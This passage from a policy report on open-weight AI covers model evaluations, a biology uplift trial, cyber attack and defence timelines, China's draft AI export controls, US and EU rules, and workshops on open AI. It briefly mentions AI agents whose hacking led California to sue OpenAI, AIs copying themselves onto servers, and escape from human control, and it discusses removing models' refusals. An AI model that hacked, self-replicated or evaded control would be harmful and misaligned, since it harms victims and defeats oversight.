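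The Kimi K3 assessment by CAISI and the British AISI came from outside the developer, four days before Moonshot released the weights, but the institutes had no power to stop the release. Their results also show how quickly a reassuring test can go out of date. K3 completed a simulated network attack once, less than a year after gpt-oss had failed at every simulated attack it attempted, though the two models faced different simulations.

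### A trial with laboratory novices

A model's high score on a biology test is worrying only if the model can help somebody do something in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only instruction was safety lessons and a short course on using AI, which everybody took before the random assignment.

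The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their usual filters on dangerous biology switched off, so the trial is a reasonable stand-in for one using open models of the same ability.

The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, which was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62,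 which is consistent with anything from a slight handicap to a large benefit.

The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further, even though few finished.

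The physical work was part of the difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand technique by watching it done. The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch, often suggesting the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. People who used AI more did not do better.

The same generation of models helped novices a great deal with biology problems that needed no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems of this kind, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the models often did even better on their own. Anyone who looked only at this study would greatly overestimate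 how much AI helped novices with laboratory work in 2025.

### What openness itself adds

Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helps novices beyond what the internet provides. The marginal risk of an open model is smaller, because people could already get some help from closed models. Suppose 6.6% of novices with a laboratory complete the central tasks using the internet. Their statistical estimate of AI's effect on those tasks was a 1.32-fold improvement, which would raise the figure to 8.7%. If a closed model with its safeguards on provides half of that improvement, an equally capable open model adds only about one percentage point. If the improvement were 2.35-fold, the top of their range, the open model would add more than four points.

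In 2025 closed models probably already provided well over half of the help that an open model could give. Nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so an open model could add little. Closed companies have since become stricter. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that Anthropic's Fable passes even simple biology questions to a weaker model. When a closed company improves its safeguards, it increases the marginal risk of everyone else's open releases, even if those models are no more capable.

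The trial used models from mid-2025. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year, so anyone could download a rough equivalent by mid-2026. The results are therefore a fair guide to open models of about that time, but a poor guide to the stronger models that have followed.

Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues worry that small increases in risk add up over many releases. They recommend assessing a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds.

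### The adaptation buffer

If dangerous abilities will eventually reach open models, the time before they do becomes valuable. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She notes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very quickly. A government that wants to stop anyone from having a model that can help with a particular attack must therefore watch smaller and smaller computers every year, and its controls become more intrusive and less effective.

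She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium, until the authorities have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Controlling real nuclear weapons was easier, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that the controls were still enormously costly, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

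Toner proposes using the buffer to prepare instead. For cyber security, she suggests helping power and water companies rework their defences, building the newest AI into widely used protective software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, her examples include checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stocks of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and means these only as a sketch. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued for reducing the harm from an AI ability that has spread, because controlling its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

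The buffer begins when people can clearly see a dangerous ability coming and ends when it is widely available, so it can be longer than the capability lag. If researchers recognise the danger six months before the best closed model reaches it, and open models follow four to seven months later, defenders have ten to thirteen months. Toner supports lengthening the buffer through better forecasting, which starts it earlier, and a modest delay in open releases, which ends it later. She thinks many people who call for stopping the spread of AI would, if pressed, settle for something close to this.

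She does not promise that it will work. Several threats might arrive together, or somebody might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, ending the buffer without warning. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to an AI that escapes human control.

### How the Mythos buffer went

Anthropic deliberately created such a buffer on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, without releasing it to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave selected technology companies access under Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on earlier models also applied to Mythos, open models would match it between early August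 and early November 2026. Withholding a model might lengthen the lag, because other developers cannot distil a model they cannot access.

Defenders have not used the time very well. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that Mythos and other new models let people find more flaws, faster, but that people have not fixed them any faster. Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them before an attacker with a similar model finds the same ones.

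Another problem is who gets early access. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, sees the lag as a possible benefit if closed companies share dangerous abilities with defenders first, but asks who counts as a defender. The large technology companies in Glasswing can protect many customers by fixing their own products, but they cannot install the fixes for a hospital that runs old software and has nobody to update it.

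The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open-weight models' lag behind frontier models in hacking ability has narrowed since 2025, and that AISI warns this gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* recalls an earlier warning, that disinformation would make open text models intolerable somewhere between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It says this did not happen because disinformation had other bottlenecks, but acknowledges that open image models did enable nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. It leaves open how much people can repair in the most important software during a few months of private access, and what they will never repair.

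### Who gains more in cyber security and biology

In cyber security, attackers and defenders both look for flaws. An attacker then has to build an attack that uses the flaw, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes from finding it. A defender has to write a repair, test it, release it and get people to install it. AI can speed up the writing and some of the testing, but many organisations are slow to install repairs.

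Suppose an organisation installs updates 30 days after they appear, and an attacker needs 20 days to work out an attack from an update. The organisation is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. If the organisation then updates within five days, the exposure falls to four. The danger comes mostly from slow installation, which better AI for the defender's programmers would not change. The attacker's side of this example already seems realistic, since the open model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox repairs into working attacks before users had received the repairs.

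IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that attackers also have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers. A criminal can use a model on a stranger's network without seeking approval, while a bank has to make sure the model doesn't break anything.

Open models have particular advantages for defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. An organisation can do this without sending its private code to another company, and without a supplier's filter wrongly flagging its work as an attack. Hugging Face has used open-weight models in its own defence, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the longer run, software companies can also search their code before release, when attackers cannot yet see it.

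Nobody has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. The evidence suggests that attackers gain more at first, while much of the world's software is old and unrepaired, and that defenders could overtake them if organisations installed repairs much faster. Filtering does not resolve this, because Moonshot's test combined finding flaws with exploiting them, and a model that does worse on it may also be worse at helping defenders.

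Biology differs because attackers and defenders both have to do slow physical work. The laboratory trial shows how hard this is for an untrained attacker, even with the equipment provided and no need to buy anything suspicious. Defenders need vaccine trials, factories and warehouses, which an AI model can help to plan but cannot replace. Trained biologists probably gain more from AI than novices do, because they can tell when an answer is wrong. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that exceed its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%. Far more trained biologists work on cures than on weapons, but one who works on weapons might be enough to start an epidemic, and the human body can't be patched like software. The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out of models is therefore stronger in biology, where filtering has also worked best.

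### Bearing on the six futures

These experiments mainly concern how well safeguards hold and how strong society's defences are, two of the variables that separate the futures. The written scenarios assumed that users could remove any safeguard within months. That is still right for refusals, but it may be too pessimistic for safeguards on factual knowledge. This possibility slightly improves the prospects of every future in which open models last.

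Publicly provided open AI could benefit most from data filtering. A public institution that trains a model from scratch can filter the data and publish what remains, as the makers of Apertus and OLMo publish their data, so that outsiders can check the filtering. It would have to withhold the removed documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Filtering helps little if open models spread unmanaged, because some developer will always skip it. The Mythos episode is discouraging for defensive decentralised development, since even well-funded defenders with early access found flaws faster than anyone could repair them.

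The laboratory trial gives governments little reason to end the open period over biological risks, at least for models like those of mid-2025. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial with models from 2026 or with trained biologists as participants. Nor has anyone compared what one group can do with an open model to what another can do with a well-guarded closed one, which would directly measure the marginal risk of openness. O'Brien and colleagues' filter has withstood heavy fine-tuning in small models, but researchers have yet to repeat the test on a model near the frontier.

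Researchers now know fairly precisely how many steps of a simulated attack an open model can complete. The largest gap in their knowledge is how many months a typical clinic, water company or town hall needs to protect itself after a warning.

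## What governments have done and what they can still control

Governments could give clinics and water companies more time to prepare by slowing the arrival of stronger open models. China's government has the most power to do this because Chinese companies supply most of the strongest open models. In October 2026 it drafted rules that would let it slow their release. American officials have acted mainly on chips and closed models. The European Union exempts all but the most powerful open models from some of its rules.

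### China's draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 more additions, 23 of them in AI. Companies would be barred from exporting six of the AI technologies and would need a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

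The banned group includes AI that can write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The restricted group includes the weights and source code of the most powerful models. A model qualifies as one of these if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten.

The draft covers a model that passes any one of the three tests. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, reads it this way, Jincheng Tongda & Neal call the tests alternatives, and *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, joins them with "or". The Straits Times gives the impression that the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security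 or the economy if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat such data as a separate reason for control. This control has its own exceptions, one of which requires, among other things, that important data make up no more than 0.1% of the data the developer used.

Kimi K3's size alone, at 2.8 trillion parameters, puts it in the restricted group, though it falls well short on computing. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached 10^26 operations, and that Epoch AI puts the highest total at about 2×10^25, a fifth as much.

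Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 and the same size, activates about 104 billion parameters at a time, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. By this rough calculation, a developer would have to train such a model on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. That is more than four times the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. A rule based on computing alone would miss China's best models, which may be why the draft also counts parameters.

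Developers could avoid the size test by keeping their models just under two trillion parameters. For now, the test affects few of them. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above the threshold since mid-2024. None are from DeepSeek or Z.ai, though ChinaTalk expects those companies' next releases to exceed it. Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is much vaguer, because officials could look at general ability, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name an organisation whose ranking counts. K3.1 Pro came thirteenth on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they handle real users' tasks, so the test would not cover it on that ranking. But it came second among six leading models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line. Counting worldwide use could also cover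 smaller models, since the five with the most tokens on OpenRouter in June 2026 were all open-weight.

### Publishing and exporting under the draft

The draft treats the same restricted model differently depending on how foreigners get to use it.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Online service, such as an app, a website or requests from other software | Outside the controls |
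| A lightweight version on a phone or other device | Outside the controls |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights delivered privately to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
| Weights published for everyone | An export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |

K3 is in the last row because Moonshot published it in July. A new model of that size would be in the row above. The commerce ministry promises that companies will be able to publish almost as soon as they file the form. But Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear how this would work in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

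Even if approval takes minutes, officials will know about every restricted release in advance and can slow down or stop the approval process. The automatic route also covers only restricted technologies, so if officials decided that a new model met the description of a banned hacking tool, its developer could not use that route to publish the model.

The rules would also make it slightly more attractive to keep models closed. A developer that serves foreign users from China needs no licence and keeps all the revenue, while one that publishes the weights has to file a form and then compete with hosts that paid nothing for training. The paperwork is a small burden compared with the lost revenue, but both discourage publishing.

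### What has happened since

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners or sell control of it to a foreign owner. They decide for themselves whether they must register. Registration is separate from a licence, and the Beijing lawyers warn companies against treating the proposed bans as current law. ChinaTalk found no interim duty like this in earlier revisions and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

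Registration has not stopped developers from publishing. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media have an interest in making the process look smooth. But on 5 November Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is well over the proposed size limit, on Hugging Face for anybody to download, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms.

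Alibaba has been more cautious. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, mid-November) reported that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. The article links these decisions to the government's proposed export ban. That is plausible, but Z.ai had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model in August, two months before the proposal. Alibaba may also have withheld the weights to earn more from its best model.

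The consultation closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of the controls and of the registration duty was still unsettled. On 3 December, a third law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still described the controls as a proposal. Companies must keep registering until the ministries finish the catalogue.

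Chinese officials continue to praise openness. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, defends the controls partly by pointing to the lenient treatment of open releases. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, the country's internet regulator co-hosted a conference in early November with open source as its key theme.

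China therefore seems willing to tolerate most models being open while those at the frontier are closed, and perhaps to tolerate open frontier models if its companies build them. It is also preparing the means to end the open period. In the scenario *Arms race*, China first had to merge its AI companies into a consortium. Under the draft, officials could achieve much the same result by refusing licences.

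### An American order that switched off a closed model

The American government has shown how quickly a state can stop a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department had withdrawn the order by early July, according to the Chinese trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026).

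No order could have done the same to K3. The Commerce Department also treated access to an online service as an export, whereas China proposes not to regulate such access. For a foreign company that had built its products on Claude, the episode was a good argument for open weights, since a copy on its own machines would have kept working. If the models had turned out to be dangerous, it would have been an equally good argument for closed weights.

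The American government has been more reluctant to interfere with publication. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised support for open models.

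Much of the industry wants to keep it that way and signed a July 2026 letter in support of open weights, though Anthropic did not. Nvidia signed the letter, and in March it had formed a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines and others to build open frontier models, as Shivam reports. But a company can support everyone's right to publish without publishing its own best work. Meta, for example, signed the letter three months after it launched Muse Spark as a closed service.

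### Distillation and the Entity List

American companies also want help against distillation. A closed developer such as Anthropic can close the accounts of anyone it catches copying, or sue them for breaking its terms. Neither does much about a competitor in Beijing, whose model keeps what it has already learned. The June order would have been far stronger, because it would have barred foreign developers from using the model and so from openly collecting its answers. It would also have cut off every honest foreign customer. A narrower rule would have to distinguish those customers from developers copying the model, who can spread their questions over many accounts to avoid detection.

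Another option is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American suppliers may not sell to without a hard-to-get licence. In 2025 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration had still not listed them as of June 2026 because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services.

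Listing DeepSeek would have little effect on the models it has already published. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and an American who downloads DeepSeek's weights sends it nothing. Large American businesses might still drop its models for fear of further restrictions. The listing would mainly affect DeepSeek's next model, if the company still depends on buying American chips or software legally. The delay suggests that relations with China matter at least as much to the decision as the danger of the models.

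### Where the European exemption stops

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on open models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

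The exemption has two important limits. First, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require some users to obtain a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence requires this of larger companies that sell access to the model, so K3 would probably not qualify.

The second limit on the exemption is the model's power. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and such a model loses the exemption even under the freest licence. Its provider must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft. A model with K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters would cross the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a leading model. K3.1 Pro is therefore very likely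 above the European threshold but far below the Chinese one.

Some of these duties make little sense for an open model. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider cannot recall copies on other people's computers. The duty to test a model is more useful, as long as the provider does so before publishing it.

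This part of the Act does not cover most people who modify an open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule exempts people who make uncensored versions as well as thousands of harmless fine-tuners.

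European rules can also lead a developer to leave Europe out. Meta's 2025 terms for Llama 4 gave people and companies based in the European Union no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and every Llama 4 model Meta released was multimodal. Europeans could still find the files, but a law-abiding company could not build on them. A rule that deters legitimate users more than criminals makes publicly provided models more attractive to Europe, if someone funds them.

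### Chips and cloud computing

After a model is released, governments can still act on the businesses that use it and on the things people need to run it. For very large models, the most obvious of those things is chips. Even when heavily compressed, K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 18 of them just to load the model.

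On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on selling chips to foreign data centres. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes limits on sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and new licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department wants to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips in somebody else's data centre.

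This rule may slow the open frontier more than any law about publication, because it makes it harder for Chinese companies to train new models. But chip shortages have not stopped those companies so far. They have turned to designs that use only part of a model at a time, and K3 came close to the frontier on some tests with far less computing power than China's proposed threshold.

Chip controls do much less to restrict people who run smaller models on gaming computers, because nobody can control the sale of those computers tightly enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that models for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so an ability that needs 18 expensive chips today may need one ordinary gaming computer in about a year.

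People who cannot buy the chips can rent them. A cloud company knows who is paying and can cut a customer off, so it is well placed to stop a huge training run or an AI that keeps copying itself onto new servers. It would struggle to catch one criminal with a downloaded model, because renting 18 chips for an afternoon looks like ordinary business and the company cannot see what its customer is doing without inspecting private work. Such a customer might also spend very little. AISI estimated the cost of a simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19.

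### Hosting sites

Hugging Face could deter casual users by removing a dangerous model, but others would still find it on a file-sharing network or a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. So far, Hugging Face has tolerated even models altered to stop refusing requests.

In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open, according to The Next Web. The purchase gives the main library of open models a rich owner with a commercial reason to keep people downloading them. It also gives the US government more influence over the site, because Nvidia depends on American export licences and would find it hard to ignore an official request. If the government asked it to remove Chinese models, Nvidia would have to weigh its promise against the risk to its chip sales.

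Removal works best in the first hours after a release, when few people have a copy, but the danger is usually unclear then. As a compromise, hosting sites could briefly delay publishing very capable models while independent testers examine them. A developer in a hurry could publish elsewhere, but it would lose some of the publicity that Hugging Face brings.

### Deployers and liability

Governments can regulate organisations that use a model in their products, whatever the model's origin. The AI Act generally exempts open-source AI systems, but not from its bans, its transparency duties or its rules for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, a recruitment company will not be able to avoid them by choosing an open-source model.

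A government can restrict a chatbot service without restricting the model's weights, as Italy did in January 2025. Its data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run them without sending data to China. That is a good result for a regulator concerned with privacy, but it doesn't help one worried about what the model can do.

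Liability also works best against organisations that can pay. A new EU directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation if a defect injures them or damages their property. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the whole product. A hospital supplier that builds an open model into a device therefore has a reason to test the model properly.

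This kind of liability hardly applies to deliberate misuse. A model built for hacking is not obviously defective when it hacks well, and the criminal who used it may be anonymous or have no money. Victims might sue the original developer, but a court would have to decide whether the developer was responsible for what a stranger did with a modified copy. It is easier to identify whom to sue when the model is closed. California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking in the summer of 2026, according to CyberScoop, and OpenAI had been running those agents itself.

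A strict rule could make developers liable for any harm their weights helped to cause. No company could estimate what it might owe, so the rule would probably end most large commercial releases in the countries that adopted it, but it would not affect developers without assets there.

### Does restriction only move the risk?

Opponents of restrictions say that people who cannot get one open model will use another, or share copies where nobody can study them. They argue that the danger then stays the same, but researchers and regulators can no longer see it. Supporters reply that even a restriction that some people evade delays harm and gives defenders time.

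How long a restriction delays access to a capability depends on the next-best model that remains available. If Moonshot had decided in July 2026 not to publish K3, it would have delayed access to comparable hacking capabilities by five weeks at most. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and by October that model led the open models on Epoch's cyber index. In five weeks, a hospital that takes 30 days to install updates could have completed one round.

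A Chinese decision to stop all such releases would have had a much larger effect, because it would have covered both Moonshot and Z.ai. An American ban on its own would have the least effect, because the best open models would still be available from China. American researchers would also lose domestic models that they could study more easily.

Restrictions also stop unskilled people more often than skilled ones. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model, and 900 of them would give up if it were not on a well-known site. The other 100 are more skilled, and each would do 20 times as much harm as one of the 900. The restriction then stops 90% of the people but only 31% of the harm. This supports opponents of restrictions when the main fear is a capable criminal gang or a state. The case for restriction would be much stronger for deepfakes of classmates, where most offenders have little skill.

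The claim that restricting open models would make their risks harder to see is right about bans but much weaker against registration. When Moonshot publishes weights, any university can examine them. If China allowed only private sales, outsiders would know the model mainly through its answers, while insiders or thieves could still leak the weights. Under the interim registration duty, the government learns about a release and everyone else still gets the model.

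Announcing a restriction in advance can also make the risk arrive sooner. China's draft rules exempt weights that are already public, which ChinaTalk notes gives developers an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final. A rushed release gives testers and defenders less time, whereas the restriction's supporters want them to have more.

The supporters' case is strongest for abilities that no open model has yet, because there is no substitute and a few months' delay could give enough time for a specific job, such as repairing the flaws that a closed model has just found. The case is weakest for abilities that open models already have. Ding and Anderson, citing the security company CrowdStrike, report that hackers have used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and no rule on future releases would take that model away from them.

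A delay of more than a few weeks would therefore need China's agreement, and probably a matching limit on American open models so that China did not lose customers to them. In its statement on the draft, which appears in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry proposes that countries work together on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. It also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Favoring members works for technology that companies transfer privately, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, non-members get the same file as members.

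## Workshops in which people chose a future for open AI

A few organisations have asked groups of people what they want from open AI before anyone writes a rule, whereas China's ministries invited comments on export rules they had already drafted. Smith and colleagues published the most detailed account of such a workshop in June 2026, at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Their participants largely agreed about the world they wanted but proposed conflicting ways to achieve it.

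### How the workshop ran

The organisers had a list of 88 people to invite and found 12 more through a nomination form. Of these 100, 75 registered. Some knew open-source software or open AI well, and others worked on human rights, fairness or sustainability. The first day consisted of talks and panels. On the second, participants worked in groups of seven to nine, which the organisers had mixed by sector and background. The groups stayed together all day so that each session could build on the last.

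The groups first imagined the world they wanted in ten years, including its values and the part AI played in it. They then proposed actions that would lead there, under eight headings, including governance, funding and infrastructure. Finally, they listed what researchers still needed to find out. In each session, people wrote ideas on sticky notes, sorted them into clusters and looked for themes.

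This is a form of backcasting. RAND (2025) describes an earlier workshop that applied the method to AI and also drew on lessons from history. RAND and the Long Run Institute held it in Washington in June 2024.

In a full backcast, each step has a date. Suppose a group wants every public hospital in its country to run an independently tested open model ten years from now. Hospitals need a year or two to install it, so the tested model has to exist by year eight. Somebody must set up a testing body by about year five, so parliament has to approve the funding by year three. The group then knows what to demand of parliament and by when. Smith and colleagues' participants did not produce a full backcast. Their published actions have no dates or costs, and few name who should act.

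The organisers chose not to seek consensus. They cite research suggesting that groups under pressure to agree suppress minority views and conflicting interests, and they wanted those conflicts in the open. They expected the visions to converge anyway, but participants described futures that reflected their own professions and values, and the researchers found the common themes afterwards.

### Agreement about the destination

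Participants wanted a world where everyone has the means to live a dignified and fulfilling life, and where people develop and govern AI for that purpose. The recurring themes were social and economic justice, human connection, democratic control, personal autonomy and care for the environment. They described AI as a digital commons, a resource that people share and look after together.

Few people oppose dignity or human connection, and an executive at a closed AI company could endorse most of this vision. But participants also wanted openness in data, software and infrastructure, not only in models, a more demanding standard that most of today's prominent open models would not meet.

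The actions participants proposed were more specific. They included public computing centres, "public option" AI systems, payment for people who contribute to open projects, and purchasing rules that would require a government's suppliers to document their models. Several groups wanted smaller models instead of endless growth. Another proposal was to make it possible to withdraw a model or have it unlearn something, which could work for closed models but not for weights that are already public.

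Publicly provided open AI is the closest of the six futures to these proposals. But participants described many arrangements, suited to different places and purposes, and did not want one public model to serve everybody.

### Four disagreements about how to get there

After the workshop, Smith and colleagues looked for proposals that could not easily coexist and grouped them into four tensions. Participants had seldom argued about these tensions directly. The tensions appeared mainly when participants turned their hopes into actions, sometimes within a single group.

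Participants differed on whether openness is good in itself or only as a means to something else. A group that leaned towards the first view wrote "open = inclusive" and "open = unbiased". Others valued openness when it helped a community or weakened a powerful company. The difference matters most when a model does harm. One proposed action was a "safe harbor for open developers", which would protect people from legal penalties for releasing models. Another was a "liability regime that holds developers accountable for foreseeable harms". A third was to hold open models to no higher ethical standards than closed ones.

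A law could combine protection and liability by shielding developers who test a model properly before release and holding the others responsible. But every developer can foresee that some users will strip out a model's refusals, so a strict court might consider the resulting harm "foreseeable" and hold even a careful developer liable. Lawmakers would have to say whether the protection covers such cases. Open models can also be biased, as DeepSeek's silence about Tiananmen Square shows, although open weights make it easier for outsiders to find a bias and train it away.

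Another tension is between releasing more models and helping people use them. Some participants thought of openness mainly as producing models, while others wanted education, support and small models built for a particular need. Smith and colleagues point out that the two are compatible but compete for resources. The computing time available to OpenEuroLLM is worth roughly $20 million, which could instead pay 200 people $100,000 each to spend a year helping schools and clinics use existing models. Someone would buy the computing time if they wanted open models to match the frontier, but would probably hire the people if they wanted a clinic to benefit next year.

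Participants also disagreed about whether openness should be compulsory. One group's actions included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". The same conflict arose over data. Publishing recordings of a minority language could help a model serve the language's speakers, but could also let a company profit from material they never agreed to share.

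The workshop's proposals on public purchasing include a possible compromise in which publicly funded systems are normally open, with narrow exceptions where openness would endanger vulnerable groups. Somebody still has to judge the exceptions before release. When the judge is unsure, a strict mandate requires the developer to publish, while a conditional rule lets it wait.

The last tension concerns power. Some participants expected openness to bring inclusion and shared control more or less by itself. Others thought its value depended on who builds, governs and uses the models, and wanted people around the world to take part in developing them. Participants also discussed how open projects could become powerful enough to rival the closed laboratories while staying decentralised.

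Smith and colleagues conclude that none of these positions is simply right or wrong, because they rest on different values. That is convincing for the first and third tensions, but the last is largely a question of fact. Open weights have made it easier for customers to leave a supplier, but still only a few companies can train leading models. So far, the participants who thought openness was insufficient have the better evidence. The conclusion should also worry companies' critics, because if there is a respectable argument for every degree of openness, a company can defend whatever degree suits its business.

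### The Columbia Convenings

Some of these disagreements had already come up in February 2024, when Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) reports that some people in the field value openness for its own sake and others see it as a means to other goals, which is the first of the tensions above.

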